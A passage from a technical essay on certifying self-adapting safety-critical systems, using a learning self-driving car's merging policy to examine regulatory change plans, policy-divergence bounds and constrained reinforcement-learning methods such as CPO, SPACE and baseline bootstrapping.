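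In 2024 the FAA thought that harmonised methods for safety-critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It called methods for systems that keep learning in operation a lower priority that needed more research first. Industry is also starting with learned systems. SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which the FAA lists as a standard for learned AI. The FAA expects that other types of learning may need their own standards.

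The difficulty comes partly from DO-178, the main guideline for airborne software, which sets objectives that developers must meet, such as tracing code to requirements and verifying that it meets them. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, written for the FAA, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) examined how well these objectives suit software that changes its behaviour during flight. They found the question extremely difficult to answer for adaptive systems in general but manageable for a specific one, and worked through the objectives for an example controller.

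Wilkinson and colleagues explain that safety assurance assumes engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. The merging car makes it hard to meet the objectives that depend on each part of this assumption. A requirement to "merge safely" does not specify which gaps the car should take after a year of learning. Engineers can't predict its later policy without knowing what traffic it will meet, or verify a policy that doesn't exist yet. The learning algorithm, by contrast, is ordinary fixed code that they can trace and test. A developer could therefore show that the algorithm updates its parameters exactly as designed without showing that the resulting policy is safe.

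Wilkinson and colleagues recommended considering adaptation at the level of the whole system and identified further objectives at that level. In *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) likewise regard changing behaviour at runtime as conflicting with certification guidelines in many ways. They propose searching for failures in simulation before flight, then monitoring the aircraft in operation and switching to a backup controller when its predicted path becomes unsafe.

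### Rushby on keeping adaptation small

Flight control is a simpler version of the merging car's problem. An ordinary flight controller compares the aircraft's actual motion with the motion the pilot commanded and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. Engineers use a mathematical model of the aircraft to prove that the controller is stable, then show that it tolerates modest inaccuracies in the model, such as those caused by dents or a different distribution of weight. An adaptive controller also adjusts its own parameters in flight.

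In his slides *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, lists several obstacles to certifying adaptive controls. The adaptation mechanism and the controller share one task and could interfere with each other. Engineers cannot prove stability against a fixed model if the aircraft learns the model in flight. The software is also no longer the deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm that DO-178 expects. Rushby also cites the crash of an adaptively controlled X-15 research aircraft.

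Rushby thinks advanced control theory could overcome the first two obstacles, and outlines an argument in two halves. If the adaptation is small, the ordinary controller keeps the aircraft stable. If the aircraft is stable, the adaptation stays small. This sounds circular, but it works if each half carries the system forward in time. Let aₜ be the size of the adaptation at step t and eₜ the size of the control error. Suppose engineers can prove that

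if aₜ ≤ α and eₜ ≤ ε, then aₜ₊₁ ≤ α and eₜ₊₁ ≤ ε.

If both limits hold at take-off, they hold at every later step, because neither can be the first to fail.

Only half of this argument applies to the merging car. A small change in its policy may well leave the traffic around it much as it was in the tests. But normal traffic doesn't keep the change small, because the learning algorithm still favors raising the probability again, so somebody has to impose the limit from outside. Rushby also considers a monitor that forces the adaptation to stay small, although the software would still not comply with DO-178.

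Rushby's preferred design limits the aircraft's state. In Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, an uncertified adaptive controller flies the aircraft until it reaches the edge of a safe region, where a certified backup takes over. The FAA asks why the backup should not fly all the time if it can guarantee safety. For routine flight, Rushby answers that the backup can be crude because it "merely" has to be safe. Conventional designs may need as many as 30 sets of controller parameters for different speeds and weights. With a simple backup, engineers could certify far fewer sets and leave efficiency to the adaptive controller.

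Rushby is much more sceptical about using adaptation to save damaged aircraft. Certification would require assumptions about the damage, and he considers it almost impossible to state useful ones. He also thinks that nobody could certify an automatic switch to an adaptive controller after damage, and that pilots would never use a manual switch.

### An illustrative change plan for the merging car

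The invented plan below applies the FDA's structure to the merging car. It assumes a fleet of 10,000 cars, each making four merges a day and adapting its own policy. As before, the approved policy merges into gaps of under two seconds with probability 0.1, and such merges made up 1,000 of the million merges in the approval tests. The example also assumes that the driver behind braked hard in 10 of those 1,000.

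| Entry | What the plan would permit or require | Could a regulator check it today? |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | Only the probability of merging into a gap of under two seconds. All other software stays frozen. | Yes, by comparing the frozen software with the registered version. |
| How it changes | Automatically, in each car, at most once a day, with a record of every change. | Yes, from the records. |
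| Deviation limit | The probability stays between 0.05 and 0.15 in every situation. Short gaps account for at most 0.15% of the fleet's merges. | The numbers, yes. There is no accepted way to decide whether they are safe. |
| Tests before approval | 15,000 merges into short gaps without a collision, using policies from across the permitted range. | The count, yes. There is no accepted measure of how closely test traffic must match real traffic. |
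| Impact assessment | Effects on the safety monitor and on drivers behind, including the combined effect of the whole fleet's changes. | Partly, mainly by reviewing the manufacturer's reasoning. |
| Rollback trigger | All cars return to the approved policy after any collision in a short-gap merge, or if drivers behind brake hard in 20 or more of 1,000 such merges. | The mechanism, yes. There is no accepted figure for how much hard braking signals a given collision risk. |

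The figure of 15,000 merges depends on the deviation limit. Suppose the regulator will tolerate at most 0.1 extra collisions per million merges. The limit lets short gaps rise from 0.1% to 0.15% of merges, which is 500 extra short-gap merges per million, so the collision rate in short gaps must be below 0.1/500, or 1 in 5,000. By the 3/n rule, 15,000 merges without a collision establish this with 95% confidence, provided the gaps in the tests resemble those the cars later take. If the cars could make 5% of their merges into short gaps, the tests would need about 1.5 million merges without a collision, about a hundred times as many.

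Collecting even 15,000 short-gap merges on the road would take more than a year, because the fleet makes 40 a day under the approved policy. On a test track, at one merge every three minutes, it would take 750 hours of driving, with professional drivers or robots in place of the public. Simulation is faster still, but the regulator then has to trust that the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

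The rollback trigger is also slow. At the upper limit the fleet makes 60 short-gap merges a day, so the first batch of 1,000 takes about 17 days. If hard braking stayed at its original rate, chance alone would set off the trigger in about one in 300 batches. If the rate doubled, the first batch would set it off only about half the time. Pooling the fleet's results also hides which cars are responsible, and a single car making four merges a day would need centuries to make 1,000 short-gap merges.

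A regulator would have the most difficulty with the deviation limit. Even a change of 0.05 in a probability can add up, because it applies to each decision and a car on a slip road decides repeatedly. If the car faced ten short gaps in succession, the approved policy would take one of them with probability 0.65, and a policy at the upper limit with probability 0.80. The lower limit matters too, since a car that waits too long can run out of slip road. Testing only the two extremes is not enough, because a car could learn to take more short gaps beside lorries and fewer everywhere else. With 1,000 distinguishable situations, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of upper and lower limits.

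The FDA's patient monitor avoids this difficulty because its plan sets limits on measured performance, and the manufacturer can measure sensitivity before each release. Collisions are too rare to measure this way, so the merging car's plan has to limit changes to the policy instead. That limit helps a regulator only if somebody can work out how many extra collisions a given deviation could cause.

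## Measuring how far a policy has moved, and what that says about safety

To limit how far a policy deviates, engineers need a measure that they can compute before the car drives and that bounds how often it crashes. They can measure change in the policy's parameters, in the probabilities it gives to actions, in the situations the car reaches, or in outcomes such as collisions. Parameters are the easiest to compare but the least informative about safety. Collisions are too rare to count before each change, so most theoretical work compares action probabilities and derives what the differences imply for outcomes.

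### Why parameters are a poor guide

Suppose the merging car computes a score w·g − b, where g is the gap in seconds, and merges when the score is positive. With w = 1 and b = 2, the car merges only into gaps longer than two seconds. A gap of 1.99 seconds scores −0.01, so the car waits. If learning lowers b by 1%, to 1.98, the car merges into that gap.

Now suppose learning changes w to 1,000 and b to 2,000 instead. The parameters have moved more than 100,000 times as far, but every score is 1,000 times larger. No score changes sign, so the car makes the same decisions as before. Similarly, in many neural networks, doubling all the parameters that feed one layer and halving the weights that leave it does not change the output.

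A limit on parameter distance would permit some dangerous changes and forbid some harmless ones. Achiam, Held and colleagues note in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) that ordinary policy-gradient training, which nudges parameters in the direction that raises reward, uses this distance to limit its steps. Comparing parameters can still confirm that nothing has changed, as a checksum does.

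### Three ways to compare action probabilities

Engineers can feed the same recorded situation s to the approved policy π and the adapted policy π′, then compare the probabilities that come out. This takes no driving. The usual measures are:

- Total variation distance: TV(s) = ½ Σₐ |π′(a | s) − π(a | s)|. This is the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any set of actions, from 0 to 1.
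- KL divergence: KL(s) = Σₐ π′(a | s) ln[π′(a | s) / π(a | s)]. This is the average log-ratio of the probabilities. It is zero when the policies are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value.
- Maximum policy ratio: the largest value of π′(a | s) / π(a | s) for any action.

The table applies them to a car that either merges or waits.

| Probability of merging, approved → adapted | Total variation | KL, averaged over the adapted policy's actions | KL, averaged over the approved policy's actions | Maximum ratio |
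|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 4 |
| 0.0001 → 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.036 | 0.0095 | 100 |
| 0 → 0.001 | 0.001 | infinite | 0.001 | infinite |

Total variation barely changes when a rare action becomes a hundred times more likely. In the last row, the car has begun taking an action that the approved policy never takes, so no approval test can have covered it. The maximum ratio detects this, but KL divergence detects it only when it averages over the new policy's actions, because an average over the approved policy's actions gives no weight to an action that policy never takes.

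By Pinsker's inequality, total variation (TV) is at most √(KL/2). This holds for KL in either direction because TV is symmetric, as Jia, Wang and colleagues explain in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026). If the policy ratio is at most ρ, then TV is at most 1 − 1/ρ, so a ratio limit of 1.01 keeps TV below 0.01. However, the ratio can be infinite even when TV is tiny.

For continuous actions such as acceleration, the ratio may have no maximum. Suppose the approved policy draws its acceleration from a bell curve centred on 1 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the centre moves to 1.1 and the width stays the same, TV is about 0.2, but the ratio keeps growing as acceleration increases. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) derives a formula for the maximum, which is finite when the new curve is narrower than the approved one. If the new curve is centred on 1.1 with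 a standard deviation of 0.1, the maximum is about 2.4.

A deterministic approved policy is even harder to handle, because any change of action gives a total variation of 1 and an infinite ratio, whether the car brakes slightly harder or swerves into the next lane. A regulator would need a physical measure instead, such as the difference in braking force.

### How changed actions lead to changed situations

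A car that merges sooner meets different traffic afterwards. To describe this, researchers use the discounted distribution of visited states, which weights each state by how often and how early the car reaches it:

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), with t running from 0 without limit.

Achiam and colleagues proved that the total variation distance between the two policies' state distributions is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance between their action distributions, averaged over the states that the approved policy visits. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99, so an average action difference of 0.01 could, in the worst case, put the car in almost entirely different situations.

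Measuring the states directly requires driving or a trustworthy simulator. Action probabilities are easier to measure, so it matters how much we can guarantee about failures from them.

### The additive bound

Suppose the total variation between the approved and adapted policies is at most ε in every state, and let H be the number of decisions that count. Two cars start in the same situation, one following each policy, and at each step both use the same random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the approved car merges when u is below 0.1 and the adapted car merges when u is below 0.4, they disagree only when u is between those values. The probability of this is 0.3, which equals the total variation in that state.

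Mathematicians call this a coupling, and one exists for any two distributions. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, use it to compare whole trips. While the cars agree, and the surrounding traffic gets the same random numbers too, they stay in the same state. They agree at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, so they agree at all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. If they never disagree, either both fail or neither does. Therefore

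Pr(failure under π′) ≤ Pr(failure under π) + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 600 (one minute of driving at ten decisions a second), the added term is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.45. If the approved policy fails three times in a million, the adapted policy is guaranteed only to have a failure probability of no more than about 45%. The illustrative change plan tolerated an extra risk of 0.1 per million for each merge. To keep the added term below that, ε would have to be about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

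The bound is this loose because it counts every disagreement as a crash. Better algebra cannot fix this, because in some cases every disagreement does cause a crash. Suppose the approved policy never swerves into the next lane, while the adapted policy swerves with probability 0.001 at each step and crashes whenever it does. The adapted policy's failure probability over 600 steps is then 0.45. Total variation measures how much probability has moved, not how dangerous the new actions are.

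### The multiplicative bound

A limit on the policy ratio excludes that example, because the adapted policy cannot take an action that the approved policy never takes. The probability of one particular trip is a product:

Pr(trip) = Pr(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

Changing the policy alters only the H factors that contain π. If each grows by a factor of at most ρ, the probability of the whole trip grows by at most ρᴴ. Adding up all the trips that end in failure gives

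Pr(failure under π′) ≤ ρᴴ × Pr(failure under π).

Cloete and colleagues prove this result and use it to certify adapted policies. Under the bound, rare failures stay rare when ρᴴ is small, and failures that are impossible under the approved policy remain impossible. But the factor compounds with every decision. The table compares the two bounds for an approved policy that fails with probability 3 in a million over the period.

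| Decisions | Additive bound, ε = 0.001 | Multiplicative bound, ρ = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.3 in a million |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.1 in a million |
| 600 | 45% | 1,200 in a million |
| 6,000 | 99.8% | no information (above 1) |

The probability of a failure could reach the multiplicative bound only if that failure required the car to take an action with the maximum ratio at every step. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if merging becomes more likely, waiting becomes less likely. Cloete and colleagues say the bound is loose because it scales up the probability of every action at once, which makes the total exceed 1.

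The change plan in the previous section lets the probability of taking a short gap vary between 0.05 and 0.15 around an approved value of 0.1, so ρ is 1.5. If the car meets at most ten short gaps on a slip road and decides once at each, the general bound is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. This is looser than necessary because the car merges only once. The worst case is nine waits, each at most 0.95/0.9 times as likely as before, followed by one merge that is 1.5 times as likely, which gives a product of about 2.4. The approval tests bounded collisions at 3 per million merges, so the adapted policy's bound is about 7 per million instead of 173. This is still far above the 0.1 extra collisions that the plan tolerated, but calculating the tighter bound required no new tests.

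Both bounds assume that the starting conditions and other drivers' responses stay the same. If human drivers learn to exploit or avoid the adapted cars, the transition probabilities change and neither bound applies as written. Cloete and colleagues' theorem can also cover changed traffic if someone can put an upper limit on how much more likely each combination of action and response becomes.

### The performance difference lemma

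A more exact method takes into account how dangerous each changed action is. Let V(s) be the expected discounted safety cost from state s onwards under the approved policy. The cost advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = E[c(s, a) + γV(s′)] − V(s).

This is the extra expected cost of taking action a once and following the approved policy from then on. A positive cost advantage is bad. In their 2002 paper on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what researchers now call the performance difference lemma. For costs, with C(π) summed over an unlimited number of steps, it is

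C(π′) − C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A(s, a)],

where the states s come from the adapted policy's own distribution d_π′ and the actions a from π′.

The proof adds up the discounted advantages along a trip that the adapted car drives. Each γV(s′) cancels the −V(s) of the following step, leaving the adapted policy's total cost minus V(s₀), the approved policy's expected cost from the start. If γ = 0.99 and the adapted car's choices add one billionth to the expected number of collisions at an average step, the total rises by 100 times as much, or one ten-millionth.

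The lemma is exact, but it averages over the states that the adapted policy will visit, and before deployment the manufacturer has data only from the approved policy. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". The manufacturer can instead estimate the change in cost using the adapted policy's actions in the states that the approved policy visits. This estimate is accurate for very small changes to the policy, and researchers have proved a series of bounds on its error for larger ones.

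### Bounds on the estimate's error

Kakade and Langford's bound applies when the car follows the approved policy with probability 1 − m and some other policy with probability m at each step. Schulman and colleagues extended it to any policy that assigns probabilities to actions, replacing m with the largest total variation distance between the new and approved policies in any state. Achiam and colleagues replaced that maximum with an average over the states the approved policy visits.

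The table states the three results in terms of costs, using the simplified form of Kakade and Langford's bound that Schulman and colleagues quote. M is the largest absolute expected cost advantage in any state. For a mixture, the expectation is over actions from the policy being mixed in. A_max is the largest absolute cost advantage of any single action. The examples set γ to 0.99, M and A_max to 1, and each measure of deviation to 0.001.

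| Bound | Deviation measured by | Largest error in the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade and Langford | Mixing probability m | 2γMm²/(1 − γ)² | 0.02 |
| Schulman and colleagues | Largest total variation ε in any state | 4γA_max ε²/(1 − γ)² | 0.04 |
| Achiam and colleagues | Average total variation, TV_avg | 2γM TV_avg/(1 − γ)² | 20 |

The first two rows contain squares because the estimate already includes the effect of the first disagreement between the policies. The estimate goes wrong only when the policies disagree again, in a state the car might not otherwise have reached. When deviations are small, a second disagreement is much less likely than a single one.

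The bound by Achiam and colleagues does not square the average policy change, because a small average still allows the policy to change completely in some states. In the example, this makes the bound 500 times weaker than the one based on the maximum change, but engineers can estimate an average from recorded driving.

Training algorithms usually limit KL divergence instead of total variation. Total variation is the measure that arises naturally from these proofs, as *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, and KL enters through Pinsker's inequality. If the average KL divergence is at most δ, and the estimated cost of the new policy is within the safety limit, Achiam and colleagues show that the true cost can exceed the limit by at most

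√(2δ) · γM/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and M = 1, this is about 1,400. If the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The bound is fourteen times the largest possible total, so it rules out nothing. If the only cost is 1 for a collision that ends the trip, the total cannot exceed 1.

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments with simulated robots. With M = 1, the formula gives an excess of about 5,600, although the maximum possible cost is 200. The robots stayed close to their safety limits, so the formula describes a worst case that training may never come near. But a certificate has to cover the worst case, and guaranteeing at most 0.1 extra collisions per million with γ = 0.99 and M = 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻²³.

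### What an average can hide

Schulman and colleagues wanted to limit the KL divergence in every state, but this required too many constraints to be practical. They limited the average instead, as a "heuristic approximation", and it performed similarly to the per-state limit in their experiments. Researchers still use averages. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) defines its trust region, the set of policies within a stated distance of a reference policy, by the expected KL divergence over visited states. Jia and colleagues, who train language models, replace the worst-case maximum with an average over a batch.

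The substitution is dangerous for certification. Suppose that in one merge in 100,000 the car faces a short gap beside a lorry whose driver cannot see the car, and that merging there causes a collision half the time. In this situation, the approved policy merges with probability 0.01 and the adapted policy with probability 0.99. The two policies are identical everywhere else, and the car makes one decision per merge.

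In the dangerous situation the KL divergence is about 4.5, but averaged over all merges it is 0.000045. That is less than one two-hundredth of the usual limit of 0.01, so the adapted policy easily passes the check. But a fleet that makes 40,000 merges a day, as in the change plan, would go from one such collision every 500 days to one every five days.

Engineers who estimated the average from recordings might miss the change, because a random sample of 10,000 merges has a 90% chance of containing no example of the dangerous situation. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) notes that high-risk events such as aggressive cut-ins are extremely rare in naturalistic driving data.

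Kakade and Langford also noticed this weakness when studying how to improve policies. Average performance is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", which makes such improvements hard to learn. It is equally insensitive to a policy getting worse in those states. They addressed the problem by starting the learner in a wider spread of states. A regulator could similarly require the comparison to use a set of situations in which rare hazards are heavily over-represented.

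Limiting the largest policy change in any state avoids the dilution caused by averaging over states, but it also restricts harmless changes, such as a new preference between two equally safe lanes. Ideally, the limit would be tight where a wrong action is dangerous and loose elsewhere. The performance difference lemma supports this, because it shows that changing an action's probability affects expected cost in proportion to that action's cost advantage. However, engineers know the least about cost advantages in rare situations, which is where they most need them to set the limit.

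### What a regulator would have to specify

A regulator would therefore have to choose a measure of closeness before "the adapted policy must stay close to the approved one" could serve as a rule. A ratio limit suits a policy that assigns probabilities to a few distinct actions, because it prevents the car from doing anything untested. Total variation and KL divergence suit continuous actions better, but give much weaker guarantees about rare failures. A rule that uses KL divergence must also state its direction. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) shows that a divergence that is never smaller than the average KL divergence can replace it in these guarantees, which leaves some room for measures designed around particular hazards.

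As with the FDA's patient monitor, the regulator must set the limit relative to the approved version. If the limit were instead a ratio of 1.01 relative to the previous night's policy, nightly updates could raise the probability of a dangerous action from 0.01 to 0.38 in a year.

The regulator must next decide whether the limit applies to every possible state, to a listed set of test situations, or to an average over states. If it chooses an average, it must also set the weights. Checking every state in advance is impossible for a car with cameras, but software can enforce a limit in each state as the car reaches it.

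The longer the horizon, the more a small change can compound. At ten decisions a second, a ten-second merge has 100 decisions and an hour's drive has 36,000. A regulator might prefer to certify single merges, but the bounds then hold only if each merge begins in the same range of conditions as in the approval tests. A car that has driven more boldly on the way to the slip road may begin the merge outside that range.

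Finally, the threshold should depend on how much failure the regulator will accept. If the regulator allows the failure probability to double, at most, over a ten-second merge with 100 decisions, then ρ¹⁰⁰ must not exceed 2, so ρ can be at most about 1.007. An approved probability of 0.1 could then rise only to 0.1007, which leaves the car almost no room to adapt. If the car may depart from the approved policy at only one of those decisions, ρ can be 2 there and the probability can rise to 0.2. Restricting which decisions may change therefore gives the car much more room to learn than spreading the same tolerance over all of them.

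## Keeping a learner near the approved policy during training

Without constraints, the merging car's learning algorithm would raise the probability of taking a short gap well above the 0.15 that the illustrative change plan permits. Engineers can prevent this by penalizing the learner for deviating, forbidding updates beyond a set distance, moving the policy back after each update, or making the learner copy the approved policy wherever data are scarce. A distance limit also needs a fixed reference point, which the best-known algorithms lack.

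### How small steps add up

Trust-region algorithms usually measure each update from the policy just before it. The earlier bell curve of accelerations was centred on 1 m/s², with a standard deviation σ of 0.2 m/s². For two bell curves of the same width, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². A limit of 0.01 per update lets the centre move by up to 0.14 standard deviations, or about 0.03 m/s². If harder acceleration earns more reward at every update, these moves add up in the same direction.

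| Updates | Centre of the curve (m/s²) | Standard deviations from the approved policy | KL from the approved policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 14 | 100 |

When updates all move the policy in the same direction, its KL divergence from the approved policy grows with the square of the number of updates. After 100 updates the old and new curves barely overlap, although every update passed its check. If the updates had gone up and down at random, the typical distance would be only 1.4 standard deviations. But a reward that favours bolder driving will usually keep favouring it, so the updates tend to go the same way.

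If engineers measured the same limit from the approved policy, the centre could never pass 1.03 m/s², however many updates the car made. A certified learner would need both this limit and one around the latest policy. The learner predicts the effect of an update from data that the latest policy collected, so a limit around that policy keeps the prediction accurate, while the limit around the approved policy keeps the approval evidence relevant.

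### Charging for deviation

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward. The learner maximises

J(π) − w · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the approved policy and the weight w sets the price of deviation. Each update changes the parameters in the direction that raises this total. Elastic weight consolidation applies the same idea to the parameters themselves, charging more for changes to those that mattered most to the old task.

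Even with a penalty, a learner will move away from the approved policy if the reward is high enough. For a single decision, the best policy multiplies each approved probability by e^(Q/w), where Q is the action's estimated value and w is the penalty's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the approved car merges with probability 0.1, w is 1, and merging now saves one second compared with waiting, the adapted probability is 0.23. If merging saves three seconds, the probability rises to 0.69, so the car moves much further from its approved policy even though the weight is the same.

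The saving is also an estimate. If the learner estimates three seconds when the true saving is one, the error alone raises the probability from 0.23 to 0.69. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a worst-case bound on such shifts in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*. The bound grows exponentially with the size of the error divided by w.

Engineers can penalise safety costs in the same way, and the results are just as sensitive to the choice of weight. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area. The robot collected reward but broke the constraint by a wide margin when the safety cost had a weight of 1, and it never learned to earn any reward when the weight was 5.

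An adjustable weight avoids the guess. After each update, the algorithm sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)),

so the weight λ rises while the cost C(π) is above its limit d and falls while it is below. The step size η controls how quickly this happens. The method usually reaches a policy that meets the limit in the end, but the policies along the way may not. In one run by Achiam and colleagues, the robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. The cost then rose faster than the weight could follow. A car that learns in traffic drives every one of those intermediate policies on a public road.

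### Hard trust regions

Constrained policy optimization, which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, replaces the price with two limits. They described it as the first general-purpose method of its kind to guarantee near-satisfaction of safety constraints at every update. At update k, the algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises the expected reward advantage, E[A_r(s, a)], subject to

C(πₖ) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d  and  average KL(π ‖ πₖ) ≤ δ.

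Here A_r and A_c are the extra reward and extra cost of taking an action instead of following the latest policy πₖ. The states come from πₖ's driving, and the actions come from π.

In practice, the algorithm runs πₖ to collect data, estimates how small parameter changes would alter the reward, the cost and the KL divergence, and solves a simplified version of the problem. It then shortens the step until the estimates satisfy both limits. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the cost limit, it takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost. Achiam and colleagues also added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, which left a safety margin. In the simplest tasks, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit, because this kind of learner reduces the cost only as far as the limit requires.

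For the merging car, the cost limit would do very little. If the only cost is a collision and the latest 10,000 merges included none, the estimated cost and every estimated cost advantage are zero. That leaves only the KL limit, which allows the drift described above because it is measured from πₖ, and πₖ changes with each update. Engineers could add a third limit, average KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ B, but the average can stay below B even if the policy changes dangerously in a rare situation.

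*Embedding Safety into RL* later changed the shape of the trust region by replacing average KL divergence with a measure that acts as a barrier at the edge of the safe set. This set contains the policies whose expected cost is within the limit. The trust region then lies wholly inside the safe set, and updates tend to run along its edge instead of straight at it. According to *CSPO* (2026), if the current policy is unsafe, the method switches to lowering the cost within an ordinary KL trust region. The method still measures distance from the latest policy, and it can find the edge of the safe set only as accurately as the learner can estimate costs.

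### Projection after each update

Constrained policy optimization sometimes has no solution, because no policy near the latest one meets the cost limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) avoids this by splitting each update in two. The algorithm first improves the reward within the trust region, ignoring the cost. It then projects the result onto the safe set, which means replacing it with the nearest policy that meets the cost limit. As *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) writes the second step, the algorithm chooses π to minimise

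D(π, πₖ₊½)  subject to  C(πₖ) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d,

where πₖ₊½ is the policy after the reward step and D is a distance.

The 2020 paper reports reward and constraint satisfaction as good as or better than those of earlier methods in all its tests. It also reports that KL divergence worked better as the distance measure on some tasks, and ordinary distance between parameters on others. *Embedding Safety into RL* says projection makes training more stable but further hinders the search for reward. The projection also relies on the same cost estimates as before, so a policy can satisfy the formula and still be unsafe where the estimates are wrong. The method doesn't include an approved policy, so it returns the learner to the safe set but lets it drift anywhere within that set.

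### A baseline that may itself be unsafe

Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, added a fixed reference to this scheme. Their algorithm, SPACE, makes each update in three steps:

1. Improve the expected reward, keeping the average KL divergence from the latest policy within δ.
2. Project the result onto a region around a baseline policy π_B, the policies for which E[Σ γᵗ KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π_B(sₜ))] is at most h.
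3. Project that result onto the policies whose expected safety cost is at most d.

The second step adds up divergence over a whole trip. With γ = 0.99, a KL divergence of 0.01 in every state gives a total of 1.

Yang and colleagues did not assume that the baseline is safe. It might be a human demonstration or a policy trained for another task. If the baseline exceeds the cost limit, a small region around it may contain no safe policy, and the second and third steps would then conflict. SPACE therefore starts with a small h and increases it whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the last update. In the experiments, each increase was proportional to (C(πₖ) − d)², so h grew more when the policy's cost was further from the limit.

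They compared SPACE with five other methods on five simulated control tasks:

| Task | Reward for | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collecting green apples | Only a limited number of red apples |
| Circle | Moving in a wide circle | Stay in a narrower safe area |
| Grid | High traffic flow through a network of traffic lights | No light stays red for more than 7 seconds in a row |
| Bottleneck | High traffic flow where lanes merge | Human-driven cars are slow for at most 10 seconds |
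| Car racing | Covering as much of the track as possible | Brake at most 5 times |

On average, SPACE had a tenth as many constraint violations as the other methods and earned 40% more reward. In the three harder tasks (grid, bottleneck and car racing), it was the only method that ended up meeting the constraint every time. Some of the other methods penalized the learner for deviating from the baseline, with a weight that either stayed fixed or faded over time. In car racing, where the baseline came from a human player who scored badly, the fixed penalty kept pulling the learner towards that player's driving. The fading penalty improved the reward only slowly and led to more violations.

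These results are good evidence that a fixed reference can speed up safe learning, even when the reference is poor. In the grid task, the baseline broke the constraint but still helped the learner satisfy it sooner. The results are much weaker evidence about road safety. Each curve averages only five runs, and the limit of five brake applications rewards smooth driving but could keep a car on a public road from braking for a pedestrian. The learners also broke their constraints early in training, which does no harm in a simulator.

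The widening region is the main difficulty for certification. SPACE earned less reward when the region's size, h, was held constant, and in the circle task the adjustable version earned 2.3 times as much. But a regulator who has approved a limit cannot let the learner enlarge it whenever reward falls. The finished policy can also lie outside the region around the baseline, because the safety projection comes last. That order seems right if the cost estimates are good. If they are poor, the algorithm may exceed a limit it can compute exactly in order to meet one it can only estimate roughly.

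Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the region may never grow enough to include the best policy. They suggest running the algorithm several times, each time using the last learned policy as the new baseline. This might well find better policies, but it would bring back the moving reference. A regulator would have to examine each new baseline for an approved car as if it were a new release.

### Copying the approved policy where data are thin

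A distance limit treats familiar and unfamiliar situations alike. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) instead presents a method that lets the learner change its behaviour only where it has enough data. The paper has in view agents that run on many devices and "cannot be patched quickly", so a bad update could do harm for a long time. The method trains on a fixed set of records, so it suits central retraining better than learning on the road.

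The algorithm counts how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. All the remaining probability goes to whichever well-recorded action has the highest estimated value. Here is an invented example for the merging car, with a threshold of 50:

| Action beside a lorry | Approved probability | Times recorded | Estimated value | New probability |
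|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 | 100 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Slow down and merge behind | 0.4 | 80 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| Speed up and merge ahead | 0.1 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.1 |

An ordinary learner would always merge ahead, based on 20 records. Baseline bootstrapping keeps the probability of merging ahead at 0.1 and improves the choice between the other two actions. It would keep the same probability if merging ahead looked bad. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that treats the baseline's probability as a maximum, so the learner can drop a rare action that looks bad. The variant usually performed better but has no proof of safety.

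In a small grid world where moves sometimes go in the wrong direction, Laroche and colleagues repeated data collection and training 100,000 times. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, even from large datasets, because some actions appeared in the data only once or twice. Baseline bootstrapping did at least as well as the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs, except for a slight shortfall with a low threshold and only ten recorded trips.

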